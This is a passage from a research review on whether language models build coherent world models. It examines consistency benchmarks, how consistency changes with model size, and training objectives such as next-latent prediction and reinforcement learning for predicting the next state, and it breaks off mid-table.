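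Models can agree about neighbors without having coherent world models. Two maps can agree on which places are close together but disagree about which streets are one-way, and two models can share the same contradictions. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that some of the agreement may come from chance correlations, which multiply as models grow. Captions also describe still scenes, whereas a world model has to represent what actions do as well. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes the extension to actions as largely unexplored.

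### Good outputs from disorganized networks

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) take the opposite view in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*. They hypothesize that ordinary training tends to split a single concept into disconnected pieces and tangle together things that should be independent, which they call fractured entangled representation. For example, a network might have one mechanism for arithmetic in calculus problems and another for arithmetic in physics, so improving one would leave the other unchanged. They doubt that scale will necessarily fix this and expect the problem to be worst where training data are sparse.

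Kumar and colleagues' evidence comes from very small networks, each of which draws one picture by converting a pixel's coordinates into a color. Because the only inputs are pixel positions, the activity of every neuron can also be displayed as a picture. Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. One of these drew a skull, and the researchers used ordinary training to make a second network draw the same skull. The two networks' outputs were practically the same, but their neurons were organized very differently, and only the Picbreeder network built the skull from simple, reusable patterns.

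This proves that networks with very different internals can produce the same outputs, so good performance doesn't guarantee good organization. The result is weak evidence about language models, however. Kumar and colleagues treat the picture as an analogy for everything a language model knows, but learning to draw one picture puts little pressure on a network to reuse anything. The comparison also favors the Picbreeder network, because the trained network had to copy a picture that the Picbreeder network had arrived at through its own structure.

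In November 2026, a team that includes two of the same researchers showed that adding a second network can help ordinary training produce tidier networks (*Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026). The second network learns to compress the first one's activations, and the first is rewarded for being easy to compress. The team tested this on a small transformer learning division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around at 97 like hours on a clock. Without the second network, the transformer fit its training examples in under 1,000 steps but took about 79,000 to get new problems right. With it, a typical run took about a twelfth as many steps to get new problems right. The plain transformer also developed regular internal patterns eventually, so its disorder on this task was temporary. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) argues that better-organized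 networks also retain more of what they learned earlier when they learn something new.

*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) reports the most informative experiment for both hypotheses. Park trained small transformers on tasks about 5,075 real cities, such as computing the distance between two of them or the angle formed by three. The training data identified the cities by code numbers and never included their coordinates. Models trained on a single task developed quite different internal maps, but models trained on two or three tasks had much more similar maps, even when they had no task in common. This supports the mechanism behind the Platonic hypothesis, although Park varied the number of tasks and not the size of the model.

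Park then took a model trained on all seven kinds of question, whose activations clearly showed a world map, and taught it about 100 invented cities in the Atlantic. When the model learned about them through questions about angles, it could use them in every other kind of question, but when it learned through distances, it could use them only for distances. Training on distance questions together with another kind gave worse results than training on the other kind alone, and the model tended to store the new cities away from its existing map. A model that had the invented cities in its training data from the start placed them as accurately as real ones, so their location wasn't the problem. The model had one map for answering questions about the cities it knew, but it did not reliably use that map when it learned about new ones.

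## How the consistency of answers changes with model size

Users can test whether a language model's answers fit a single world without examining its activations or fine-tuning it. On many of these tests, larger models contradict themselves less often. This trend is hard to interpret because larger models also get more answers right, and correct answers can't contradict one another.

### Agreement that comes from accuracy alone

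Suppose a model has to say whether the depot is north of the school and, separately, whether the school is south of the depot. It answers each question correctly with probability p, and its two answers have nothing to do with each other. They fit together if both are right or both are wrong, so the probability that they agree is

p² + (1 − p)²

The chance that two answers are consistent with each other is 50% for a model that guesses, 58% for one that is right 70% of the time, 82% at 90% accuracy, and 98% at 99%. The model has no map at any of these accuracies, but its answers describe a single town more often as accuracy rises.

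Accuracy also sets an upper limit on contradiction. Two answers can conflict only if at least one is wrong, so a model that gets each question wrong 10% of the time can contradict itself at most 20% of the time. At an accuracy of 60%, the limit is 80%, but the model could still be perfectly consistent if it always got the two questions wrong together. To show that larger models have more coherent world models, a study needs to find more agreement than their accuracy alone would produce, and most size comparisons don't check for this.

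In practice, more accurate models also tend to give more consistent answers. Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, gave nine models 1,433 questions that require combining several facts, such as which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital. The models ranged from about 7 billion parameters to GPT-5.1. Each model answered directly, and then again with the question split into steps: which countries were the founders, what their capitals are, and which capital is farthest north. The correlation between accuracy and how often the two answers matched was as high as 0.98.

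The steps supply a plan but no new facts, so a model that does much better with them must have facts that it fails to combine when asked directly. On one dataset, a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters got 32% of questions right when asked directly and 61% when it took the steps one at a time. For GPT-5.1, the figures were 85% and 87%. The smaller gap looks like a gain in coherence, but we can't attribute it to size, because GPT-5.1 reasons before it answers and could have split the questions into steps by itself.

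On MuSiQue, the hardest dataset for the best models, the two answers matched at most 59.7% of the time. No model got more than about 54% of these questions right, and at that accuracy, two unrelated answers would both be right only 29% of the time. The answers therefore probably matched more often than accuracy alone would explain, partly because some questions are easy however one asks them. Disagreement between the two answers was also a better sign of error in stronger models. In some cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct direct answers were over 50 times as common among questions where its two answers matched as among those where they differed. For the smallest models, the ratio was often close to 1.

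### Maps of the Earth

Geography was an early test of whether a language model's facts fit together. In 2023, Gurnee and Tegmark trained linear probes to read the latitude and longitude of landmarks from Llama 2's activations. *There is a globe in your LLM* (jacob_drori, 2024) reproduced this work on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, using probes that placed landmarks on a globe instead of a flat map. The average error on landmarks held out from training was 535 miles, about the distance from Paris to Berlin. The reproduction left out roughly 7,000 of the 40,000 landmarks because the model had put them in the wrong country, which makes the map look more accurate than it is. One reader pointed out that simple statistics about which place names occur near each other in text would probably give a similar map.

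In 2025, a blogger drew maps from models' answers. The blogger asked a model whether each point on a global grid, usually with two degrees between points, was land or water, then shaded the point according to the probability the model gave to "land". Each question was asked separately, so one answer couldn't influence another.

The smallest Qwen 2.5 model, with 500 million parameters, mapped everything as land. At 7 billion parameters, rough versions of the Americas and Oceania were separate from Eurasia, and larger models produced a recognizable Africa and South America. The smaller models drew continents as smooth blobs rather than clusters of land around well-known cities, which suggests that they had learned something about distance and not just a list of places.

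These maps show accuracy improving with size, but they are much weaker evidence about coherence. An inaccurate map can still be coherent, since a planet could be all land or have a few rounded continents. A model would be incoherent if its answer about a place depended on how someone asked, but the blogger asked about each place in only one way. Accuracy also depended on more than size. A Qwen model with further training for programming produced a much worse map than the general-purpose version, and Llama 4 Scout, with 109 billion parameters, did worse than a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Several readers also noted that a person could know the continents well and still struggle with questions about latitude and longitude.

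Within cities, models seem to know very little about what lies at a given pair of coordinates. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* tested three open-weight models with 9 billion to 20 billion parameters by having them describe locations in Los Angeles and London, then comparing the results with descriptions from Airbnb listings. Before fine-tuning, two of the models did worse than descriptions picked at random, and the third did about as well or slightly better. Style may explain some of the poor results, because the score measures similarity to the wording of real listings.

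The researchers then fine-tuned the models on listings from part of each city. Coordinates written as text worked best overall for locations in the training data. For regions left out of training, the models generally did better with a continuous code that gives nearby places similar values. On unseen parts of Los Angeles, the continuous code raised the 20-billion-parameter model's similarity score from 0.533 to 0.552. Copying the descriptions of the nearest known locations scored 0.521. With the continuous code, this model was the best of the three in Los Angeles but marginally the worst in London, so size gave no consistent advantage within this narrow range of sizes.

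### Rooms described in words

A description of a room allows more kinds of questions than a coordinate does. *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (Pan, Liao and colleagues, 2026) introduces MentalMap, a test built from 100 simulated houses, with six levels of questions about a written description. The three easier levels cover stated facts about one object, its position relative to another, or several objects together. The fourth level covers directions from different viewpoints, and the fifth covers what changes after a series of actions. At the sixth, the model has to output the scene as a graph of the objects and the relations between them.

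The researchers tested 13 models in eight languages. Two sizes of Qwen 2.5 allow the cleanest comparison:

| | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Viewpoint questions, all languages | 13.3% | 13.7% |
| Changes after actions, all languages | 30.8% | 40.6% |
| Scene graphs, all languages (partial credit) | 62.3% | 71.6% |
| Share of events that the model listed, English | 33.0% | 73.2% |
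| Score for relations in the graph, English | 66.2% | 92.0% |
| Graph fully correct after a hypothetical change, English | 46.7% | 97.8% |

The larger model was much better at following events and working out their consequences for the whole scene, both central to a coherent world model, but no better at viewpoint questions. Pan and colleagues attribute good graphs to fine-tuning rather than size, because open models with 7 billion to 10 billion parameters score almost as well on graphs as closed commercial models. Their conclusion seems too strong, given how much better the larger Qwen model did than a smaller one from the same family.

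Although the overall viewpoint score was flat, scores on individual tasks rose and fell. In English, the larger model did better than the smaller one at converting an observer's directions into the room's fixed directions (27% versus 13%), but much worse on a yes-or-no check about rotation (10% versus 90%). The smaller model's 90% probably came from a tendency to give one particular answer, since it scored between 0% and 3% on the same check in most other languages.

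Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's viewpoint score in English from 10% to 43%, but it lowered the smaller Qwen model's score by 16 points and raised the larger one's by only 4. It also made most models more likely to break the required graph format, so some of the apparent failures at that level were formatting errors.

Pan and colleagues also gave a sample of the questions to at least three native speakers of each language, who couldn't take notes. The speakers averaged 41% on questions about changes after actions and scored zero on viewpoint questions in all eight languages. Pan and colleagues conclude that holding a scene in mind from text alone overloads working memory. But they counted skipped questions as wrong, so the zeros may partly reflect people giving up. Either way, people who can picture a room scored below the models, so a low viewpoint score is weak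 evidence that a model's picture of the room is incoherent.

A model can even contradict itself within a single answer. In *Evaluating Language Models as Spatial Priors for Object-Goal Navigation* (Miura, 2026), two open-weight models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-31B, furnished rooms by writing lists of objects. Each entry gave the coordinates of an object's center and its size, followed by the wall it touched. The coordinates placed the object within 15 centimeters of the stated wall in 24.4% of cases for Qwen and 46.7% for Gemma. If the stated walls were unrelated to the coordinates, the figures would have been 9.3% and 16.1%. Qwen usually named the nearest wall, but the median distance between an object and the wall it supposedly touched was 55 centimeters.

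Miura then changed the order so the models named the wall before writing the coordinates. Agreement between the wall and the coordinates rose to 42.9% for Qwen and 90.5% for Gemma. When the prompt supplied the room, the objects and the wall for each object, agreement rose to 89.6% and 98.9%. The models can evidently choose coordinates to suit a wall already in the text, but they often fail to name a wall that fits coordinates they have just written. Their parameters were the same throughout, so a self-consistency score can depend heavily on the format of the answer.

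The more consistent layouts weren't necessarily realistic. When Gemma named the walls first, it placed objects against walls more often than people do. This held in all four types of room after adjusting for object and room sizes. Both models also placed objects partly outside the room. When the only placement instruction was to keep every object inside, 26% of Qwen's objects and 11% of Gemma's still extended beyond the room. The two models are nearly the same size, so the large differences between them must come mostly from something else, such as their training.

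### Does the amount of water stay the same?

By late childhood, children reliably understand that pouring water into a taller glass doesn't change how much water there is. Psychologists call this understanding "conservation". In *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested it in 112 vision-language models, which take images as well as text. The models saw frames from 192 videos in which one or more objects changed in appearance but kept the same number, length, volume or size, and from 192 closely matched videos in which the quantity did change. People answered 98% of a sample of the questions correctly.

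The models ranged from 1 to 76 billion parameters. Model size explained almost none of the variance in accuracy when the quantity stayed the same (R² = 0.019) and somewhat more when the quantity changed (R² = 0.239).

The first of these figures doesn't show whether larger models understand conservation better, because a model of any size that always answers "the same" gets every conservation question right, and many of the models leaned toward that answer. When the researchers gave 62 of the models blank images instead of the frames, those models answered "the same" between 71% and 86% of the time, depending on the group of questions. Across all 112 models, those that did better when the quantity stayed the same tended to do worse when it changed (r = −0.51).

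Luo and colleagues think that increasing size mainly makes models more likely to answer that the quantity has changed. But if that were the only effect, larger models should have done clearly worse than smaller ones on the conservation questions, and they scored about the same. There may therefore be a modest real improvement with size, though a comparison across so many model families can't separate the effect of size from that of differences in training.

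A better measure counts a matched pair as correct only when a model gets both videos right. On this measure, 82 of the models scored below 10%. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro, Doubao-Seed-1.6-Vision and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all since superseded, scored above 33.3%, which Luo and colleagues treat as chance. However, each question had three options, so guessing independently on each video would get both right only one time in nine, or about 11%. More models may therefore have beaten chance than Luo and colleagues suggest. Most still did worse than random guessing, because a model that always picks the same answer gets every pair wrong.

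The researchers also looked inside one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. When it wrongly answered "the same", it was more confident and gave more weight to the first frame and less to later frames than when it correctly noticed a change. We would expect this if the model represented the initial state and failed to update it, but the researchers didn't test that explanation with a causal intervention. Showing models more frames didn't reliably help, and prompting them to reason step by step made them worse at questions about number and length.

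### The same question in different words

A simple test of consistency on factual questions is to rephrase a question and see whether the answer changes. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, did this with 13 models on two sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematical ones. They turned off random sampling, so any difference between answers came from the wording. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, and automatic checks removed those that changed the meaning. Each answer received a label, such as correct, incorrect or, for factual questions, not attempted.

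Six of the models belong to the Qwen3 family. For each size, the table gives the share of questions for which different wordings produced at least two different labels:

| Parameters | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 47.6% | 31.7% | 23.1% | 20.8% | 17.2% | 16.5% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 27.1% | 21.5% | 14.6% | 9.1% | 6.3% | 12.3% |
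| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 41.1% | 39.2% | 47.4% | 31.4% | 26.0% | 25.8% |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 8.2% | 47.2% | 43.1% | 35.6% | 38.5% | 35.5% |

Larger models were generally more consistent on the first three sets, but on SimpleQA the smallest model was by far the most consistent. It also got every question there wrong in its original wording. If two independent answers are each correct with probability p, they receive different grades with probability 2p(1 − p). This is zero for a model that is always wrong, rises to 50% for one that is right half the time, and falls back to zero for one that is always right. A model can therefore look less consistent because it has started to get some answers right.

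SimpleQA has a further complication, because a model can decline to answer, and one that always declined would be perfectly consistent. Even the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was right only about 4% of the time, so most of its changes were presumably between answering wrongly and declining. Of the two 8-billion-parameter Llama models, Llama 3 had conflicting labels on 33% of the questions and Llama 3.1 on 4%. On a subset of these questions, Llama 3 declined to answer 57% of the time and Llama 3.1 95%, which probably accounts for most of the difference.

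On GSM8K, the published figures allow a rough test of whether consistency improved by more than accuracy would predict. Faghih and colleagues report how often the grade for the original wording differed from the most common grade across all wordings. We can compare this with how often the two would differ if they were unrelated but had the same accuracies:

| Parameters | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B | 32B |
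|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct with original wording | 62.7% | 83.1% | 90.8% | 93.2% | 94.6% | 94.2% |
| Observed mismatch | 17.7% | 11.4% | 5.7% | 4.8% | 3.3% | 4.1% |
| Mismatch if unrelated | 47.4% | 29.2% | 16.8% | 14.1% | 11.6% | 12.5% |
| Observed as a share of unrelated | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

On GSM8K, the observed mismatch fell by about three quarters from the smallest model to the largest, but it stayed close to a third of what we would expect if a model's answers were unrelated. Nearly all of the improvement is therefore what we would expect from higher accuracy. On MATH-500, the ratio ranged from 0.28 to 0.47, with no steady trend. Models of every size were far more consistent than they would be if their answers were unrelated, presumably because some problems are easy and others hard in any wording. Increasing model size added little to this consistency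 beyond making more of the problems easy.

Faghih and colleagues also ran the Qwen3 models with and without long written reasoning. On average across the four sets, larger models and models that reasoned were more accurate and more consistent. Even with reasoning, however, many answers still changed with the wording.

Part of the remaining disagreement may come from the test itself. Human annotators agreed that paraphrases asked exactly the same thing in 92% to 98% of the pairs they checked, so some paraphrases may have changed the question. On GSM8K, all 13 models averaged 3.3 to 6.4 points lower accuracy across the different wordings than on the original, and the strongest models lost about as much as the weakest. Such a uniform drop suggests that some paraphrases made a question ambiguous or changed its answer. Faghih and colleagues report that stricter checks left their conclusions unchanged,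 but we still shouldn't expect even an ideal model to reach zero disagreement on this test.

### Logical rules that larger models break more often

For some logical rules, consistency appears to get worse with size. Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, tested base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further. They took the probability that a model gave to the last word of a short statement, such as "A golden retriever is a dog", and rescaled it to estimate whether the model treated that word as an acceptable continuation. They then calculated the probability that a set of statements obeyed a rule, treating the statements as independent. A model passed an example if this probability was higher than it would be if each statement had a 50% chance of being true.

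The table shows the share of examples that the smallest and largest models in each family passed:

| | Gemma 3, 270M → 12B | Llama 3, 1B → 8B | Qwen3, 0.6B → 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity (a retriever is a dog and dogs are mammals, so a retriever is a mammal) | 81.0% → 40.4% | 52.7% → 35.2% | 76.4% → 56.4% |
| Implication (if a retriever is a dog, it is a mammal) | 79.7% → 45.2% | 68.7% → 50.0% | 82.8% → 64.1% |
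| Negation (either a statement or its negation, not both) | 18.5% → 19.2% | 23.1% → 22.7% | 17.2% → 20.9% |
| Exclusive categories (mammal or reptile, not both) | 48.7% → 54.7% | 64.0% → 60.0% | 58.2% → 65.9% |
| Exclusive places (Paris in France or Germany, not both) | 18.5% → 23.8% | 31.5% → 16.1% | 9.1% → 12.6% |

The implication rule shows how a better-informed model can do worse. Let p₁ be the model's rescaled probability for "dog" and p₂ its probability for "mammal". The rule fails only if the retriever is a dog but not a mammal, so it holds with probability

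1 − p₁(1 − p₂)

If both probabilities are 50%, this is 75%. A model therefore passes whenever p₁(1 − p₂) is below 0.25. A model that knows little about dogs and gives 20% to both statements passes, with a value of 0.16. A model that gives 90% to "dog" and 60% to "mammal" fails, with 0.36, even though both of its probabilities are closer to the truth.

Something like this seems to have happened in the Gemma 3 models, where p₂ was on average 0.17 higher than p₁ in the smallest model and 0.24 lower in the largest. These numbers come from predictions of the next word, and people who write "A golden retriever is a" are more likely to continue with "dog" than with "mammal", so a model that predicts text well should give "dog" the higher probability. If the numbers were degrees of belief, the largest model would be incoherent, because a retriever can't be more likely to be a dog than to be a mammal.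 The rescaling is meant to correct for this by allowing for several acceptable continuations, but it may not go far enough. Richardson and colleagues warn against concluding that larger models reason worse.

The models' failures on negation are harder to dismiss. To pass, a model has to give a statement and its negation probabilities on opposite sides of 50%. Every model did so in fewer than a quarter of the examples, and size made little difference. The same doubt about next-word predictions applies here, because a word can be an unlikely continuation of both sentences. Even so, this is some evidence that pretraining alone doesn't teach models to treat a sentence and its negation as opposites, at least up to 14 billion parameters.

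### Beliefs that other beliefs undermine

Two beliefs may be equally strong but fit differently with everything else a model accepts. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that gives similar support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible. Its belief about Oslo is more fragile. They define the stability of a belief P as the share of other statements *x* that leave it standing:

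stability of P = (number of *x* for which Pr(P given *x*) > t) / (number of *x*)

Here *x* ranges over every other statement the model does not reject, and *t* is the lowest probability of any statement it believes. The researchers estimated the probabilities by training probes on 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters.

Stability differed consistently by subject. It was typically 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for the meanings of words and 0.71 for the uses of medicines. The strength of a belief typically explained less than half of the variation in its stability, so a model that grows more confident in true statements won't necessarily hold them more stably. In 83.3% of the combinations of model and subject, less stable beliefs shifted more than equally strong but more stable ones when someone repeatedly challenged them in conversation.

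After allowing for strength, the same statements tended to be unusually fragile in almost every pair of models. These weak points may come from the facts themselves or from how people write about them, in which case adding parameters might not remove them. However, the researchers used the same statements and the same kind of probe for every model, which could also have produced the pattern. The probabilities nearly satisfied the rules that coherent beliefs must obey, but the probes may be partly responsible for that too.

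### Why the size comparisons disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from how hard each test is for the models. Consistency tends to fall with size at first when no small model can answer the questions, and to rise when most of them can. As Qwen3 models got larger, their consistency fell at first on SimpleQA but rose on GSM8K, so the same models could support opposite conclusions about scale.

The tests also differ in what they measure and which models they use, so a rise on one and a fall on another needn't conflict. MentalMap mostly compares answers with the true scene, so a model that coherently described the wrong room would score badly. Miura's wall test compares one part of an answer with another, so a layout unlike any real room could score perfectly. Richardson and colleagues measured the next-word predictions of base models, while most of the other comparisons used models trained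 further to answer questions.

Most of the comparisons also don't include the strongest models. The controlled comparisons within a model family stop at 32 billion parameters, and the largest model in the conservation study's size analysis had 76 billion. Developers rarely publish the sizes of closed models, so comparisons that include these models, such as the one by Madhwal and colleagues, can't show how much of the improvement came from size. Comparisons of older open models can also conflict, as those of the Llama and Qwen pairs did on the seating puzzles.

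## What training data and training objectives change

Training makes a world model more coherent only if incoherence leads to errors that training penalizes. Whether incoherence leads to such errors depends on the training data and on the objective, the quantity that training optimizes.

### Why varied routes should help

Suppose every training route in the four-corner town is as short as possible and goes north or south before going east or west. There are only 12 such routes between different corners, so a model could predict them all perfectly by memorizing them, without representing the current corner. If the routes are random walks instead, there are many more to memorize. Two streets meet at every corner, so there are 1,024 possible sequences of ten turns from each start, and over a million of twenty turns. Memorizing them soon becomes impractical, but there are still only sixteen states.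 A model that treats all routes to the depot alike can also apply what it learns from one of them to the rest.

When the training data comes from purposeful travelers, a model can even be right to treat two routes to the same corner differently. In the noisy taxi data, each route was the shortest under one of 50 sets of street lengths. The turns so far contain clues about which set applied, so an ideal predictor would give the next turns different probabilities after two such routes. This may be part of the reason the model trained on those routes had the lowest compression score.

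Copying an expert is different from learning the environment. *Representing expertise accelerates learning from pedagogical interaction data* (2026) scores the two separately, by whether a model's path exactly matches the expert's and by whether it is a valid path to the goal. A poor route to the goal still counts as valid if it respects the environment's constraints.

The taxi and Othello models trained on random behavior were far more coherent than those trained on purposeful behavior, but they also had far more data. To find out whether variety helps, researchers have to vary the source of the data while keeping the amount fixed.

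### Five text environments

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *From Word to World*, which fine-tuned language models to simulate five environments. ALFWorld consists of household chores, SciWorld of simple science experiments, and TextWorld of text adventures. WebShop is a shopping website, and StableToolBench is a collection of software tools that return data on request. For the first four, GPT-4o acted in the real environment, and the models learned to predict the environment's response to each action from that action and the preceding history. The training data consisted of 40,000 recorded episodes for each of the first three environments, 70,000 for WebShop, and 160,000 single exchanges from a public dataset for StableToolBench.

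The table shows how often a model predicted the next response word for word, and roughly how much data it took for the fine-tuned model to stop improving:

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples in the prompt | Qwen2.5, 7B, fine-tuned | Gains level off at |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 77.0% | 99.9% | 20,000 episodes |
| SciWorld | 73.1% | 98.6% | 20,000 episodes |
| TextWorld | 49.1% | 70.6% | 20,000 episodes |
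| WebShop | 56.7% | 79.1% | 70,000 episodes |
| StableToolBench | 0.0% | 48.9% | not reached at 160,000 |

Some of the apparent errors are only differences in wording, especially in TextWorld, where several sentences can describe the same state. The near-perfect scores also need qualifying, because in ALFWorld and SciWorld the model received a full description of the starting state, including what was inside closed cabinets. It had to track changes to a state it had been given, which is easier than inferring a hidden one.

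Li and colleagues measured consistency over long episodes by letting an agent act in the simulation and then replaying its actions in the real environment. They define

consistency ratio = success rate of the replayed actions / success rate of the agent in the real environment

The averages of 96%, 91% and 92% for the three structured environments are ratios of this kind, not shares of simulated successes that carried over. The ratio can therefore be good even when the simulation is wrong about individual episodes. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the agent in SciWorld, the ratio was 0.88, but 46% of episodes succeeded in the simulation and 58% succeeded when the actions were replayed.

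How much scale helped depended largely on the environment's complexity. Among Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, extra size, like extra data, mattered most in WebShop and StableToolBench. Household objects follow a limited set of rules, whereas the products a search will return can't be worked out from rules. Much of the trouble in WebShop seems to have come from missing facts like these rather than from contradictions. When the researchers started the simulation with real search results, GPT-4o's consistency ratio rose from 56% to nearly 100%.

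### How strong is the evidence for coverage?

The simulations worked less well for weak agents, which tend to do things that GPT-4o would not. To test whether more varied behavior would help, Li and colleagues trained one SciWorld model on 4,000 episodes from GPT-4o and another on 1,000 episodes from each of four agents, including GPT-4o. They then tested both with four agents that had supplied no training data:

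| Consistency ratio | Trained on GPT-4o only | Trained on four agents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1.06 | 1.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.92 | 0.82 |

The results are mixed, although Li and colleagues conclude that diverse behavior is crucial. The large improvement for GPT-4o-mini comes from a rise in successful replays from about 12 games in 200 to about 20. Across the four agents, the average success rate of the replayed actions rose only from 33.3% to 33.7%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had supplied a quarter of the mixed data, the ratio fell from 0.87 to 0.75. The agents in the mix were also all capable and trying to complete the task, so the experiment increased variety much less than the change from shortest paths to random walks did.

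The argument from coverage is still plausible, because a model can't learn the effects of actions that never appear in its data unless it can infer them from something else. But there is less direct evidence for this argument than the large differences between the taxi models suggest, because none of these studies varied coverage widely while holding the amount of data fixed.

### Training a model to predict its own next state

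Even with varied data, ordinary training only indirectly pushes a model to summarize earlier tokens. A transformer can look back at all of them whenever it makes a prediction, so it never has to gather everything relevant in one place. Teoh and colleagues use a method they call next-latent prediction to put more direct pressure on the model to form such a summary.

Let hₜ be the activations of the model's last layer after token t. The model computes the probabilities of the next token from hₜ, as usual. During training, a small extra network f receives hₜ and the token that actually comes next, xₜ₊₁, and predicts what the model's activations will be after that token:

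ĥₜ₊₁ = f(hₜ, xₜ₊₁)

In the town, the activations at the chapel plus the turn "east" should be enough to predict the activations at the depot. The extra network then uses its own prediction and the following token to predict the activations one step later, and so on for d steps. The full loss at each position is

L = −log p(xₜ₊₁ | hₜ) + λ₁ (1/d) Σᵢ D(hₜ₊ᵢ, ĥₜ₊ᵢ) + λ₂ (1/d) Σᵢ KL(pₜ₊ᵢ, p̂ₜ₊ᵢ)

where the sums run from i = 1 to d. The first term is ordinary next-token prediction. In the second, D measures the distance between the real and the predicted activations. The third compares the next-token probabilities that follow from each, using a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the weights. Training treats the real activations as a fixed target in the second term. Otherwise, the model could make them easier to predict by making them all the same. The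 extra network is needed only during training, so the finished model runs exactly like an ordinary one.

Teoh and colleagues prove that if a model predicts both the next token and its next activations perfectly, hₜ contains everything in the history that helps to predict the future. This is because hₜ gives the probabilities of the next token, hₜ and that token give hₜ₊₁, and repeating this gives the probability of any continuation. The theorem doesn't imply that two routes to the same corner lead to the same activations, because a model that kept a complete record of the route in hₜ would also satisfy both conditions. Any tendency to discard irrelevant history has to come from the practical difficulty of predicting it with a small network.

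On the random-walk taxi data, with d = 8, the method gave the best results of the objectives tested:

| | Next token | Several tokens | Next token and next activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid routes | 97.0% | 98.1% | 98.7% |
| Compression | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Dimensions the activations effectively use | 160 | 58 | 53 |
| Valid routes with 75% random detours | 85% | 95% | 95% |

Multi-token prediction, in the middle column, trains a model to predict several future tokens at once. It improved the handling of detours as much as next-latent prediction did and made the activations almost as compact, but it did not improve compression. A model can evidently use fewer dimensions without treating equivalent routes alike. Another variant, which predicts the future tokens jointly, lowered the compression score to 0.32.

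The advantage in compression may also be smaller than it looks, since it was only about half as large when Beckmann and colleagues tested the same two models. The internal map of streets improved more clearly in their tests, which makes sense because the method trains the model on what each turn does to its state.

Another experiment suggests that the extra network can learn a better rule than the model it learns from. Teoh and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on sequences of 12 shuffles of five objects and tested it on sequences of 36. The transformer failed, and so did an ordinary version trained on 36 shuffles. But the extra network, which took only its first state from the transformer and then updated it one shuffle at a time, was right more than 95% of the time. A shallow transformer has too few layers to work through a long chain of changes at once, a limit that doesn't apply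 to a network that updates its state at every step.

The benefits were much smaller on ordinary text. Teoh and colleagues trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of web pages. Average accuracy on eight standard tests was 58.8% with next-token prediction, and 58.8% or 59.2% with next-latent prediction, depending on d. The new objective also made the models slightly worse at predicting the next token. These tests don't measure coherence, so the models' world models may still have improved.

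### Shortcuts from looking too far ahead

*Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* explains why predicting several tokens can both help and harm a world model. This objective encourages a model to represent two histories similarly if they lead to the same future. That helps when the histories have reached the same state, but histories in different states can also share a future, and the model can then represent those states too similarly.

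In a five-place example of the problem, one training route goes from A through C to E, and another from B through D to E. A tiny model trained to predict one step learned only the links in these routes. Training it to predict two steps also strengthened the link from A to D, which neither route contains. Because C and D both lead to E, learning that A leads to E in two steps strengthened the links from A to both.

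In larger street networks, the effect was small but measurable, with the total probability on legal moves falling from 0.998 to 0.989 as the number of predicted tokens rose from one to four. The proposed remedy compares each long-range prediction with the activations the model has after reading the true steps in between, and with its stored representation of the correct token. This raised the probability on legal moves to 0.994, still below the 0.998 of the model trained to predict one token.

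On the taxi data, the researchers used shortest paths, on which models had done very badly:

| | One token | Eight tokens | Eight tokens with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | 0.108 | 0.114 | 0.143 |
| Distinction, precision | 0.357 | 0.293 | 0.285 |
| Distinction, recall | 0.210 | 0.182 | 0.201 |
| Valid routes with detours | 0.692 | 0.716 | 0.733 |

The remedy helped the model treat equivalent routes alike, but the model became worse at telling different states apart. With eight tokens, distinction precision fell, contrary to the description of the results, according to which the remedy preserves or improves it. Using four tokens reversed only part of this loss. All the compression scores remain close to zero, so changing the objective did not come close to making up for the shortest-path data.

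### Rewarding a correct next state

The objectives so far score a model on text or activations from the training data. Researchers can instead let the model write a prediction of the whole next state, compare it with what actually happens, and reward it for being right. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *RLVR-World*, did this with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They used GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of answers to the same question and gives each answer a score relative to the others:

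relative score = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Reinforcement learning makes answers with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. Ordinary training on text adds up small penalties for each token, so a prediction that puts one object in the wrong place receives only a small penalty if the rest of the text is correct. With an all-or-nothing reward for predicting the state correctly, the same mistake loses the whole reward.

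Wu and colleagues tested this on 31 text games, starting with models that they had first fine-tuned on answers from a stronger model. The table shows how often each model predicted the next state correctly, depending on whether the player's action changed anything:

| | State unchanged | State changed | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, fine-tuned | 38.9% | 24.2% | 32.9% |
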